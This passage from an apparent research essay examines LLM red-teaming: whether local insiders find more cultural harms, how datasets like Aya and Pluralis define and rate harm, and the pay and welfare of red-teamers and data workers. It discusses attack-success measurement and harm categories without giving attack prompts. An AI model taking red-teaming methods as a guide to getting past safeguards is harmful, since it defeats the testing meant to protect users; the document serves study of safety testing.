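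The result also depends heavily on how much better the insiders are at finding a harm. If each had a 1% chance of finding it instead of 10%, ten independent insiders would raise the pool's chance only from 22% to 26%. None of the studies above measured this difference for harms that people had to find for themselves.

### Whether skill, training and instructions matter more

Even if different pools find different harms, the testers' backgrounds may not be the reason. People of the same background vary widely as testers, as Marx and Dunaiski's Zulu speakers did, and a few prolific workers supplied most of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected in 2022. In a small pool, one unusually good tester could produce what looks like an effect of background.

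Practice also helps. Most of the Korean participants struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success, all within 45 minutes. They had known about the stereotype for years, so the improvement came from getting better at testing a chatbot.

Different types of testers often have different amounts of time and access. In their 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams with strict time limits concentrated on easy-to-trigger risks and sometimes left more difficult ones untested. Experts usually had more time, and some could use versions of a model without safeguards. They explored other risks in more detail, but it is impossible to tell from these exercises whether this was due to their expertise or their working conditions.

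In the 2026 simulations by Feffer and colleagues, changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average. Switching to a different target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. But the attackers were language models, so the simulations do not measure how the effect of instructions compares with that of a person's background.

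Recruiters can also select red-teamers for professional knowledge, which comes from training rather than identity. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop in which 46 people looked for responses that could harm patients. They worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinician, because developers without clinical expertise may not recognise a dangerous answer. Since every group included a clinician, the workshop can't show how much the clinicians added.

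These explanations are partly compatible, because good instructions can pass an insider's knowledge on to everyone else. An organiser who learns of the Ga fishing taboo can ask any competent red-teamer to test for it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest replacing "race" with "caste" in STAR's instructions where that suits the country, but somebody has to know that caste matters there and which remarks about it are insulting. Insiders might therefore contribute most by helping to write the instructions, and a few of them could be enough for that.

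Software may also be able to do some of this work. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave automated attackers invented personal backgrounds, but they caution that such personas only approximate real people's perspectives.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers can't assign people a background at random, but they could have each group test both its own culture and another. Suppose they recruited 200 people in Cape Coast and 200 in Mangalore, with similar ages, education and experience of chatbots. Everyone would test the same model in English, for the same time and on equivalent pay, once on life in Ghana and once on life in Karnataka. Half of each group would start with Ghana and half with Karnataka. If the people in Cape Coast were simply better testers, they would find more harms in both tests, whereas if local knowledge mattered, each group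 would do better on its own culture.

Within each city, the researchers would pick half the participants at random for a day's training. Separately, they would give half of all participants precise instructions, as in STAR, and tell the others only which country to test. They could then compare the effects of background, training and instructions by a single measure, such as the number of distinct harms found per hour. If trained outsiders found more Ghanaian harms than untrained Ghanaians, an organiser with little money should probably spend it on training first. Results from the participants with open instructions would show whether insiders choose different subjects from outsiders when free to choose.

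People from both cities would judge the reported harms without knowing who had found them. If insiders judged only insiders' reports, stricter ratings could be mistaken for better red-teaming. To study separately which harms people notice, the researchers would also have everyone read the same set of responses and mark the problems they saw. They would then explain each problem and ask how serious it was, to see whether people who understood a harm equally well still rated it differently.

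An experiment of this size could easily detect a large advantage for insiders. At the invented rates of 10% and 0.5%, the 200 insiders would report a given harm about 20 times and the 200 outsiders about once. If the insiders' rate were only 1%, they would report it about twice, and the researchers would have to combine results for many harms to detect a difference.

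## Who decides what counts as harmful

People in Cape Coast and Mangalore can read the same response, understand it equally well and still disagree about whether it is harmful. The developer may disagree with both groups. Organisers therefore have to decide how much authority to give local testers' judgements.

The case for deferring to local people has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can recognise some harms only if they know a particular culture or history.
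2. Developers usually lack that knowledge.
3. So when local people and a developer disagree about a harm, the local judgement should prevail.

There is good evidence for both premises, but the conclusion depends on a further assumption, that whoever can recognise a harm should also decide how a model responds to it. Knowledge doesn't always give someone that authority. An interpreter may be the only person in a meeting who understands a remark, so everyone else depends on the interpreter's account of it, but the interpreter doesn't get to decide what the group does next.

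### The Aya dataset and the two meanings of "local"

Much of the evidence that recognizing some harms takes local knowledge comes from Cohere, the company behind the Aya models. It paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm "global" or "local". *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) describes the resulting Aya red-teaming dataset of 7,419 prompts.

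The writers worked from nine categories of harm:

- bullying and harassment
- discrimination and injustice
- graphic material
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, such as withholding opportunities from a group
- hate speech
- non-consensual sexual content
- profanity
- self-harm
- violence, threats and incitement

A prompt could belong to more than one category. The writers also translated their prompts into English, without using Google Translate.

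| Language | Prompts | Labelled local | Share local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 497 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 363 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 418 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 272 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 307 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 260 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 242 | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 170 | 19% |
| All | 7,419 | 2,529 | 34% |

The English writers labelled 42% of their prompts local, so English is not a neutral baseline. The differences between languages may reflect the writers as much as the cultures, because the writers chose what to ask about within each category. The labels are also uncertain. Cohere warned in its guidelines that many submissions had labelled prompts incorrectly, and the paper doesn't report how often two speakers of a language would choose the same label.

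Cohere used "local" in two senses. Its paper defines a local harm as one that people can fully grasp only with cultural or historical knowledge. One Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. An outsider may not know that the Philippine education system has left out the Badjao, an indigenous group, but would probably object to the prompt once told. On the form, however, Cohere asked writers whether a prompt was harmful only in specific cultures or languages. The guidelines gave the example of a question about the best way to consume marijuana, because many countries allow it. Outsiders understand that question, but their laws may differ.

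Deferring to local people is easy to defend for the prompt about the Badjao, where they supply a missing fact, but harder for the cannabis question, where people can know all the facts and still disagree. The 34% in the table includes both kinds of prompt, so it isn't the share of harms that outsiders would miss.

### What training on both kinds of harm achieved

Aakanksha and colleagues then used the prompts to train an early version of Aya 23, a small model, in six of the languages. They left out Serbian and Filipino, even though Filipino had the highest share of local prompts.

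The researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts in each language and had a language model write variations. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. They trained Aya 23 first to imitate the chosen answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest was general material. GPT-4 also judged the results.

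| Model | Harmful responses to local prompts | Harmful responses to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 26% | about 36% |
| Trained on global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Trained on local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Trained on both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone worked best even against global harms, which surprised the researchers. The improvement varied across languages, and in French the model trained on both kinds of harm gave more harmful responses to local prompts than before.

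Native speakers checked a sample of the responses and were much stricter than GPT-4. They judged 56.7% of the original model's responses harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% harmful. For the model trained on both kinds of harm, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Both sets of ratings showed a clear improvement, but a developer relying on GPT-4's would have thought much less work remained. Cohere had let native speakers decide which prompts were harmful, but had used GPT-4 to choose the answers the model learned from.

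Aya 23 is long out of date, and so are these results, but other researchers have continued to use the prompts. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) includes them in its tests of a classifier that detects harmful prompts, and *AprielGuard* (2025) uses them to benchmark a moderation model.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) extends this idea by using language models to turn a small set of English prompts into versions for 60 languages, some with local content. The localised prompts exposed failures that translated ones missed. This supports the premise that some harms are local, but also suggests that developers can get some local knowledge from language models. But language models also checked the prompts, so a mistake about a local custom could have survived both the writing and the checking.

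### Who decides when nobody asks local people

A developer that doesn't defer to local people still has to use somebody's idea of harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* shows whose idea that tends to be, through interviews with 22 people who had created red-teaming datasets or reused them in their research. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with outside experts on red-teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews reveal more about academic research than about testing inside large companies.

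Twenty of the interviewees treated red-teaming as a search for prompts that succeed, and cared most about success rates and coverage. Those who reused a dataset often adopted its definition of harm. One team building a dataset about stigma asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to its own members and to people living in the United States. Another researcher removed 100 copyright prompts from a test set because he disagreed with their labels. Eight interviewees had people check some of the results, but most had no particular criteria for choosing them.

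A research engineer in South Korea argued that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. Replying "that's a good question" is normal in English, for example, but sounds strange in Korean. A foreign PhD student in South Korea struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because South Korean law differed from the law at home. Under Cohere's guidelines, the student would have labelled such a prompt "local", but the guidelines do not cover how to score the model's answer.

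The lead researchers on the interview study later reviewed how 76 red-teaming papers define harm (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026). Only five papers had developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the software that scored the responses.

The choice of scoring method can change the result. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated scoring methods from these papers on the same responses. The share of Llama 3's responses judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% when Wan labelled them by hand. Some differences came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Others came from differing definitions, such as whether an absurd fake news story counts as misinformation. Wan also found that an annotator may accept an invented claim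 about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible, a mistake a local annotator could prevent.

If nobody consults local people about what counts as harmful, the decision often falls to whoever wrote the scoring software or an earlier dataset. Supporters of deferring to local people can therefore reply to critics that the alternative isn't neutral.

### Disagreement among local people

Letting local judgement prevail is hard because local people often disagree about what is harmful. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets in which people had rated content for safety or offensiveness. Of the 1,062 candidate records they searched, only these eight reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

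The researchers divided countries into four groups, using survey data on whether people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they put more weight on survival or on self-expression. In most of the datasets that could be analysed this way, about 10% of items were probably considered unsafe by exactly one group. Such an item would have passed a test that left out that group. The share fell to about 3% when the researchers required stronger evidence.

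A rater's region of the world explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, and most of the variation was among people from similar cultures. Recruiting in more countries will reveal some harms that would otherwise be missed, but one person's judgments are a poor guide to those of others from the same country.

*Pluralis v0.1* had three local people judge each response and found that their agreement varied by country. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, though different people judged the two sets. The Korean-language group was eight graduate students and a researcher, who were also co-authors of the paper.

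### Speaking for other people

Local experts may also have to judge harm to groups they don't belong to. In *Pluralis*, all four people who judged the Hindi responses for India were Hindu, so no Muslim judged whether those responses insulted Muslims. The four who judged the Tamil responses were also all Hindu. Only the group for Indian English was religiously mixed, with two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. Religious insensitivity was a more prominent cause of harm in the Indian prompts than elsewhere.

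Annotators may not even know whom they are supposed to speak for. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that people rated harm to themselves differently from harm to others, and that the size of this difference varied between demographic groups. It recommends telling annotators whose harm to consider. Without that instruction, a lecturer in Cape Coast might answer for herself, for her students or for fishermen she has never met. Such ambiguity could have added to the disagreement over Singapore's borderline cases.

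### When the majority's norm is the problem

Members of a local majority can agree with each other and still treat a minority badly. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) describe a filter for Arabic and English they developed at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The filter scores each response from 1 to 5 for safety and, separately, for fit with Arab culture. They defined cultural fit by norms that are "widely" recognised in Arab societies, and chose not to model differences within those societies.

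The search for sensitive subjects began with responses that users of an Arabic chatbot had flagged as out of line with Arab norms. Some of these complaints are easy to sympathise with, since a chatbot that recommends frog meat without mentioning dietary rules serves many of its users badly. But the subjects also include gender roles, the representation of minorities, sexuality and gender identity, where a response could lose marks for defending people whom the majority looks down on. The users who flag responses may not even be typical of the majority.

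The best version of the filter matched the annotators' average score about as closely as the annotators matched one another. That is a technical success, but the three annotators agreed only moderately, partly because some of the subjects are open to debate. Aiming for the average reduces their disagreement to a single score.

The problem extends beyond one region or religion. The students in *Going PLACES* who reported breaches of religious norms may have spoken for many believers, but perhaps not for people who had left the religion. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined how annotators label content for moderation. They described annotators unfamiliar with queer culture marking drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful while accepting the heterosexual equivalents. They added that queer annotators in hostile regions can't explain what distresses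 them without risking their safety. A local panel may therefore look unanimous because members who disagree can't safely say so. These are the participants' observations, and the workshop did not measure how often these problems occur.

Local people should have the main say on what a phrase means, whom it targets and how others are likely to take it. Whether the model should refuse, add a warning or comply is a separate decision. The people whom the response targets have a strong claim to be heard in that decision, and they may be a minority in their own country.

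### One disputed post, five methods

Saakyan and colleagues report how raters judged a real social media post that congratulates Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality" and grooming. Among raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression, 11 of 15 considered the post harmful, compared with only 1 of 5 from secular countries that place more emphasis on survival. The dataset's raters came from five countries, not including Uganda. If a model wrote such a post at a user's request, raters might disagree in the same way about whether it was harmful.

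**Majority vote.** Twelve of the 20 raters considered the post harmful, so it fails. Suppose the organiser had instead recruited five people from the first group and 15 from the second, and each group had voted in the same proportions as before. Only about seven of the 20 would have objected, and the post would have passed. Voting is a sensible way to correct for an annotator who misread something, but when groups hold different values, the result depends on how many people the organiser recruited from each.

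An arbitrator like those in STAR might find that one rater saw the post as support for a government's policy, while another objected that it links gay people with violence and child abuse. These reasons are more useful to a developer than a vote of 12 to 8. But the organiser has to choose the arbitrator, and a Ugandan official, a gay Ugandan and an academic in London might reach different verdicts. The gay Ugandan may also be unable to take the job openly.

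Fatehkia and colleagues prefer scores to yes-or-no labels because annotators tend to disagree about how serious a problem is rather than whether there is one. In the *PluriHarms* study by Li and colleagues, people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. A graded scale would show whether the raters who accepted the post had mild doubts or none.

Averaging the scores would hide much of this disagreement. If 15 people gave the post 80 and five gave it 10, the average would be 62.5, a score nobody gave. Li and colleagues instead keep each person's ratings and treat disagreement as information. A developer that wants to block harmful responses still has to choose a cutoff. When Wan and colleagues raised the cutoff on one five-point scale from 3 to 5, the share of responses that counted as harmful fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

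The organiser could **report each community's results separately**, as 11 of 15 for one group and 1 of 5 for the other, so that the disagreement stays visible. *Pluralis* does this by country and also separates safety from cultural appropriateness. Giving a clock to a Chinese colleague, for instance, is safe but inappropriate. A developer can use such results to make a model behave differently in different places.

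Country is a crude proxy for community, though, as Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge. Four people in the first group did not consider the post harmful, and we can't tell from either figure what gay raters thought. Publishing results for smaller groups would help, but it would make individual raters easier to identify, which could be dangerous for some of them.

Reporting results separately for each community also costs more, because each one needs enough raters. Language models can't yet replace these raters, since the four that Saakyan and colleagues tested did not reliably predict how each group would vote. After training, however, a small model was moderately good at identifying items likely to divide the groups, so an organiser could send those items to a wider range of people.

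Organisers can set a fixed floor of rights by excluding some questions from the vote. An organiser might rule that no model should portray gay people as violent or as a danger to children, whatever a panel thinks, and leave gifts, food and greetings to local judgement. The post would then fail even if all 20 raters had accepted it, while the advice about the clock would still be judged locally.

The hard part is deciding who sets the minimum standard. If the developer does, the standard may still reflect its own opinions. Human rights treaties have broader support, since governments in every region have signed them. But the main United Nations treaties don't explicitly mention sexual orientation, the issue in this case, although UN committees have interpreted them as covering it.

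Local law is a poor standard for deciding what counts as harmful. Annotators for *Pluralis* judged a response unsafe if it encouraged harm, danger or anything illegal in their country. This rule works well for e-cigarettes in Singapore, where they are illegal. But in a country that criminalises gay relationships, helpful advice to a gay couple could count as unsafe under the same rule.

An organiser can combine these methods. It could draft a short floor with members of minorities as well as national institutes, publish it before testing starts, and report each community's ratings separately. Arbitrators could focus on cases where people seem to have understood a response differently. The developer would then block the post about Uganda under the floor, but the organiser would publish both sets of votes so that anyone wanting to challenge the rule could see who disagreed with it.

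## Pay, employment status and protection of testers

Organisers usually report how many countries and languages their red-teamers and annotators represent, but say much less about what these people earned, what contract they had, or who helped them if the material upset them.

Critics of working conditions in the AI industry think this silence hides an unfair bargain. In their view, a company can recruit people in 30 countries and still keep its secure, well-paid jobs at headquarters. The recruits earn less, work on short contracts, read the most disturbing material and have no say in what the company does with their findings. The company needs them because they know things its own staff don't, yet it treats them as easy to replace. It can also advertise the diversity of its testers and win praise for inclusion without giving them any power.

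In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) apply this critique to red-teaming. All four work at Microsoft Research, though they used no internal company information. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, the job of reviewing social media posts. Platforms first had their own employees do this job, then moved much of it to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers had fewer protections. Gillespie and colleagues see signs of the same shift in red-teaming. They add that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. Their essay is about where the work may be heading, and they note that outsiders have had little chance to study red teams inside companies.

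*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

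If that happens often, insecure work is a safety problem as well as being unfair to testers. An organiser may recruit a Hausa speaker because she will notice problems that others miss, but gain little if fear of losing work stops her from pressing a finding that her manager doesn't want to hear.

### What red-teamers earn

Only a few organisers have published what they paid individual red-teamers, and they use different units. In 2022, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers who completed two sets an hour earned $15 to $19, and Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least that many. California's minimum wage was then $15. But a worker who spent 45 minutes on a set, perhaps because they were trying something difficult, would have earned only about $10 to $13 an hour. Anthropic paid the workers it hired through Upwork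 a flat $20 an hour, so taking longer did not lower their hourly pay.

Job advertisements show pay in more places. Crossing Hurdles' *AI Red-Teamer* offers $13.87 an hour for remote work in English and Hindi. OpenTrain AI's *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $20 to $22 an hour to applicants anywhere in the world, and Innodata's *Generative AI Associate Red Teaming Specialist* offers $25 to $30 an hour for two weeks of English-language work in the United States. Rates for specialists are much higher. Trajectory Labs advertised a two-month contract in late 2025 at $50 to $80 an hour, and Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* offers $70 to $84 an hour to experienced applicants.

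| Organiser or recruiter | Date | Where the red-teamer lives | Pay | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through Mechanical Turk | 2022 | United States | $7.50–9.50 | Five conversations |
| Anthropic, through Upwork | 2022 | United States | $20 | Hour |
| PLACES | Published 2026 | India, Nigeria, Ghana | $120–150 on average | Person, for 12 weeks |
| Crossing Hurdles | Recent advertisement | Remote | $13.87 | Hour |
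| OpenTrain AI | Recent advertisement | Anywhere | $20–22 | Hour |
| Innodata | Recent advertisement | Most US states | $25–30 | Hour |
| Trajectory Labs | Late 2025 | Remote | $50–80 | Hour |
| Mercor | Recent advertisement | Europe or United States | $70–84 | Hour |

Mercor's rate is five to six times the Hindi speaker's, but the jobs differ. Mercor wants people who have red-teamed before and can test models on subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

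The advertisements from Crossing Hurdles and OpenTrain AI are easier to compare because they describe nearly the same duties of finding reproducible failures, classifying them and writing reports. Crossing Hurdles pays about a third less, even though it also asks for Hindi. Two advertisements can't show that companies generally pay multilingual red-teamers less, and the recruiters may have had different clients and budgets. Still, one would expect a second language to raise the rate if developers found multilingual red-teamers scarce and valuable.

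Location also limits who can apply for the best-paid work. Mercor accepts applicants only from the United States and 39 places in Europe, including less wealthy ones such as Albania and Moldova. Equally skilled people in Kenya, India or the Philippines can't apply.

### What the PLACES payments amount to

PLACES paid the universities, which then decided how to reward their students. According to *Going PLACES*, the money came to an average of $120 to $150 for each student and supervisor. If 200 students shared a university's target of 5,000 prompts equally, each would write 25, or about two a week, and the payment works out as follows:

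$120 ÷ 25 = $4.80 per prompt

$150 ÷ 25 = $6.00 per prompt

In Kano, 183 identified students produced about 26 unique prompts each, close to the plan, but in Cape Coast, 81 students produced about 61 each. If they also received $120 to $150 on average, they earned only about $2 to $2.50 per prompt. They may have earned more, because the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid by the prompt, but the paper doesn't give the rate.

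The researchers did not publish how long the students worked, so these figures can't be converted into an hourly wage. At $4.80 to $6 a prompt, the students would have earned about $29 to $36 an hour if each prompt took ten minutes, but only $4.80 to $6 an hour if each took an hour, counting workshops, failed attempts and feedback from supervisors. The higher estimate would compare well with most of the advertisements above, while the lower would be less than half the lowest advertised rate.

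Paying per prompt may also have discouraged the long, complex prompts the researchers wanted. Unless the fee rose with difficulty, a student could earn more by writing short prompts quickly.

If all 200 students and 15 supervisors had taken part, the cost per university would have been about $26,000 to $32,000, slightly more than one of Microsoft's $25,000 gifts to a university lab. A company that can afford to develop an image model could probably pay more and still use the method.

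Some students in Ghana and Nigeria also received certificates or internet data. The data was useful but partly covered a cost of the work, because each prompt produced 12 pictures for the student to load. A certificate is useful only if an employer or university recognises it.

Prizes are a riskier form of pay for testers. OpenAI reserved its $25,000 biosafety prize for the first person to succeed, so others could work just as many hours and not receive it. That may suit a salaried specialist who tests out of interest, but someone who needs the income can't rely on a prize.

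Other organisers reveal less about pay. Aakanksha and colleagues, for example, don't say how much the writers of the Aya prompts earned. In its job listing *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety*, Cohere offers contractors in Canada or the United States about $40 an hour and warns them to expect explicit content. A figure for the Filipino and Serbian writers would let outsiders judge whether Cohere values such work equally wherever people live.

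### What moderators and data labellers report

The worst conditions critics describe are mostly those of content moderators and data labellers, who prepare the examples that models learn from. For example, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. These workers were not red-teamers, and their pay does not show what red-teamers earn now.

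*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) draws on requests that five former workers made to two outsourcing companies for the records held about them. The workers used European data protection law, which applied because the companies' data passed through Europe. Between November 2024 and March 2025, four of the five obtained a contract or letter of appointment.

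Teleperformance paid two workers in Kenya 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month. The lower salary, roughly $230, works out to about $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. Sama, which prepares data for AI companies, paid 60,000 shillings a month, including an allowance. Bonuses could add up to 20%, but the contracts did not specify the targets for earning them. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year each time, then for one week, then for three months.

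The two Sama workers also obtained their non-disclosure agreements, which they had signed without receiving a copy. The agreements lasted five years after the job ended and treated information about employees as confidential, which could stop workers from discussing their own hours and tasks. Sama could ask a court to order workers to keep quiet. A developer has good reason to keep dangerous new ways around its safeguards secret, but that doesn't justify stopping red-teamers from discussing their pay or health.

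In its description of a moderator's duties, Sama required strong awareness of political and social situations in the market concerned. Tighanimine and colleagues point out that neither the job title nor the salary reflected this expertise. A red-teaming contractor could make the same mistake by selecting people for their knowledge of Kano, for example, and then setting their pay as if the job didn't require it.

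Five people, all active in a moderators' union, can't represent the whole industry. A larger survey, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), had 81 respondents, nearly all of them moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of the 63 who described problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 47 lacked psychological support. The union distributed the survey through its own network, and most respondents had already left their jobs, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to take part.

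Reports from other countries describe similar problems:

- **Colombia:** AFP interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms and earns between five and 25 US cents per task.
- **Egypt:** *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people who work through international platforms as independent "work providers" instead of employees.
- **The Philippines:** Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* summarises interviews by the labour rights group Equidem. Workers reported days of up to 20 hours and work without contracts. The allegations that employers denied workers the right to organise also cover Colombia and Kenya.
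- **South Asia:** GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency, finds that many data workers there, in Southeast Asia and in Africa have no written terms of employment.

Subcontracting makes it harder for these workers to complain. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* cites an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 data work platforms. Workers may not know whether to complain to the platform or to its client. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* finds that subcontracted workers often lack a clear way to report unfair treatment.

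Some content moderators have gone to court. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* describes a lawsuit by more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company over psychological trauma. ICCR's *Exploitation of Data Workers* describes a claim by 184 moderators in Kenya that they lost their jobs for organising a union. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, according to Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026).

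This doesn't show that red-teamers in the same countries face the same conditions. Even the Hindi advertisement offers more than ten times the hourly pay of Teleperformance's Kenyan staff. But the same company can hire for both kinds of work. Scale AI, which supplied some of OpenAI's red-teamers, also used data workers in Kenya and Nigeria, and Tighanimine and colleagues report that it stopped operating there without warning the workers or paying them. A developer hiring red-teamers through such a company should ask how it has treated its other workers.

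### How far the organisers' replies succeed

Organisers can reasonably cite living costs as a reason not to pay everyone a Californian salary. A payment of $120 buys more in Kano than in San Francisco, and a very large payment might pressure a student to continue with work they find upsetting. But lower living costs don't justify every rate a contractor might choose. Most of the moderators who gave their pay in the African survey earned less than the Kenyan average, so their pay looked low by local standards too.

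Critics can also reply that a finding is worth the same to a developer wherever the red-teamer lives. OpenTrain AI's single worldwide rate suggests that recruiters can pay by the task without adjusting for location. A fair compromise would be to pay everyone the same rate for the same task, and to set it so that each person earns at least a living wage where they live. Either way, the organiser has to record hours, including time spent on training and failed attempts.

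Flexible work suits some red-teamers better than others. Two prompts a week leave a student plenty of time to study. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that American data workers also valued flexible, accessible work, though they complained about low wages and unpaid training. For somebody who relies on the income, the benefit depends on who sets the hours. Crossing Hurdles' range of 10 to 40 hours a week would pay between $139 and $555, so a worker whose company sets the hours can't predict their weekly income. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* describes a moderator whose employer repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, leaving her short of money for rent and food.

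Governments also defend such work as a source of employment. Kenya's government expects AI jobs to reduce youth unemployment, according to the national AI strategy quoted by Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers. But jobs that reduce unemployment can still be bad jobs. Sama met none of Fairwork's standards at first, then made 24 policy changes and reached 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its score later fell to 3. Outside scrutiny can evidently improve conditions, but the improvement may not last.

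The PLACES students benefited from training in how image models work and how to test them, which few universities would otherwise have taught. How much this helps them later depends on whether anyone will hire them. A student in Kano who became an excellent red-teamer could apply for OpenTrain AI's job but not for Mercor's. *Going PLACES* doesn't report whether any students found further work in testing.

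### Status, credit and future work

The word "red-teamer" covers people in very different positions. The table compares five of them, using the exercises described so far as examples.

| Status | Pay | Authorship or credit | Access to results | Route to further work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Salary | Can co-author company papers | Often wide, but confidential | A continuing job |
| Contractor | By the hour or task | Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers stayed anonymous | Depends on what the client publishes | Another contract, if the client offers one |
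| Student | About $120–150 on average in PLACES | PLACES names university staff but not students | Public prompts; pictures on request | Certificates at some universities |
| Invited expert | Fees from OpenAI's network; prizes in Singapore | Singapore named 68 red-teamers in 2026 | Public report in Singapore; OpenAI controls its own | More invitations |
| Volunteer | Usually none | Varies | A public report, if the organiser writes one | High scorers in the 2024 US exercise could join a second event |

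Employees have the most security, though Gillespie and colleagues note that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or raise concerns publicly. Outside experts are more independent but aren't always paid. According to the same essay, companies often reward them with reputation, credits for using the company's models, or job opportunities. A freelance translator in Accra often can't accept these in place of a wage, so unpaid expertise tends to come from people who already have secure jobs, such as salaried professors.

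More than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, tested models at the DEF CON conference in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues take this as evidence that an open event can bring together a wider range of people than most in-house teams do. But volunteers need spare time and usually have to get to the venue, so relying on them may exclude the poorer residents whom an organiser most needs to hear from.

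Crediting testers takes little effort but needs care. PLACES removed personal identifiers from its public data, which protects students who wrote about religion or sex but also prevents them from proving what they contributed. Organisers could let each person choose between anonymity and public acknowledgement, and give anyone who wants one a private letter describing their work.

Authorship goes further, because authors normally help decide how to present the findings. The five moderators who obtained their records for Tighanimine and colleagues took part as researchers and co-authored the paper. They chose which documents to share and discussed the analysis before publication. This would be hard to repeat with 500 students, but organisers could invite a few from each university to help interpret the results. For example, a student from Phagwara could have explained what the prompt about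 Jharkhand was meant to show.

### Distress and support

Red-teamers read disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also have to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". To find out whether a model will help a violent racist, a red-teamer may have to write convincingly as one. Earlier interviews and press reports describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers.

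Testers may find a conversation stressful even when nobody real is on the other side. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants gave what looked like electric shocks to a virtual character whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text.

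Ganguli and colleagues warned Anthropic's crowdworkers about the content and let them choose topics within their own tolerance. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers said they enjoyed red-teaming and reported no significant negative emotions. But people who disliked it could stop, and may not have answered the surveys. An organiser who assigns topics, as STAR did, removes some of the protection that Anthropic's workers had.

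The best figure for how many red-teamers want help comes from PLACES. The researchers paid for a counsellor at the university in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service, or about 47 people if the percentage refers to the 120 students identified in the data. *Going PLACES* doesn't report why they went or whether it helped. Some may have been upset by the pictures, while others may have welcomed a rare chance to discuss exams or family problems with a professional. Even so, organisers of similar exercises should expect many students to use a counsellor if one is available.

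Students in Karnataka, Kano and Cape Coast received practical advice, such as taking breaks and talking to other participants, and a list of outside resources. The paper's example of these resources is a toolkit on a US government website. A student in Kano might have found it easier to talk to a Hausa speaker who understood why a particular image was shocking.

Low use of a counsellor does not prove that people are well. Red-teamers may fear that they will lose their next contract if they ask for help, or may have no time for it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call an event safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues covered offered no formal psychological support, and one interviewee said that team members had to look after their own mental health.

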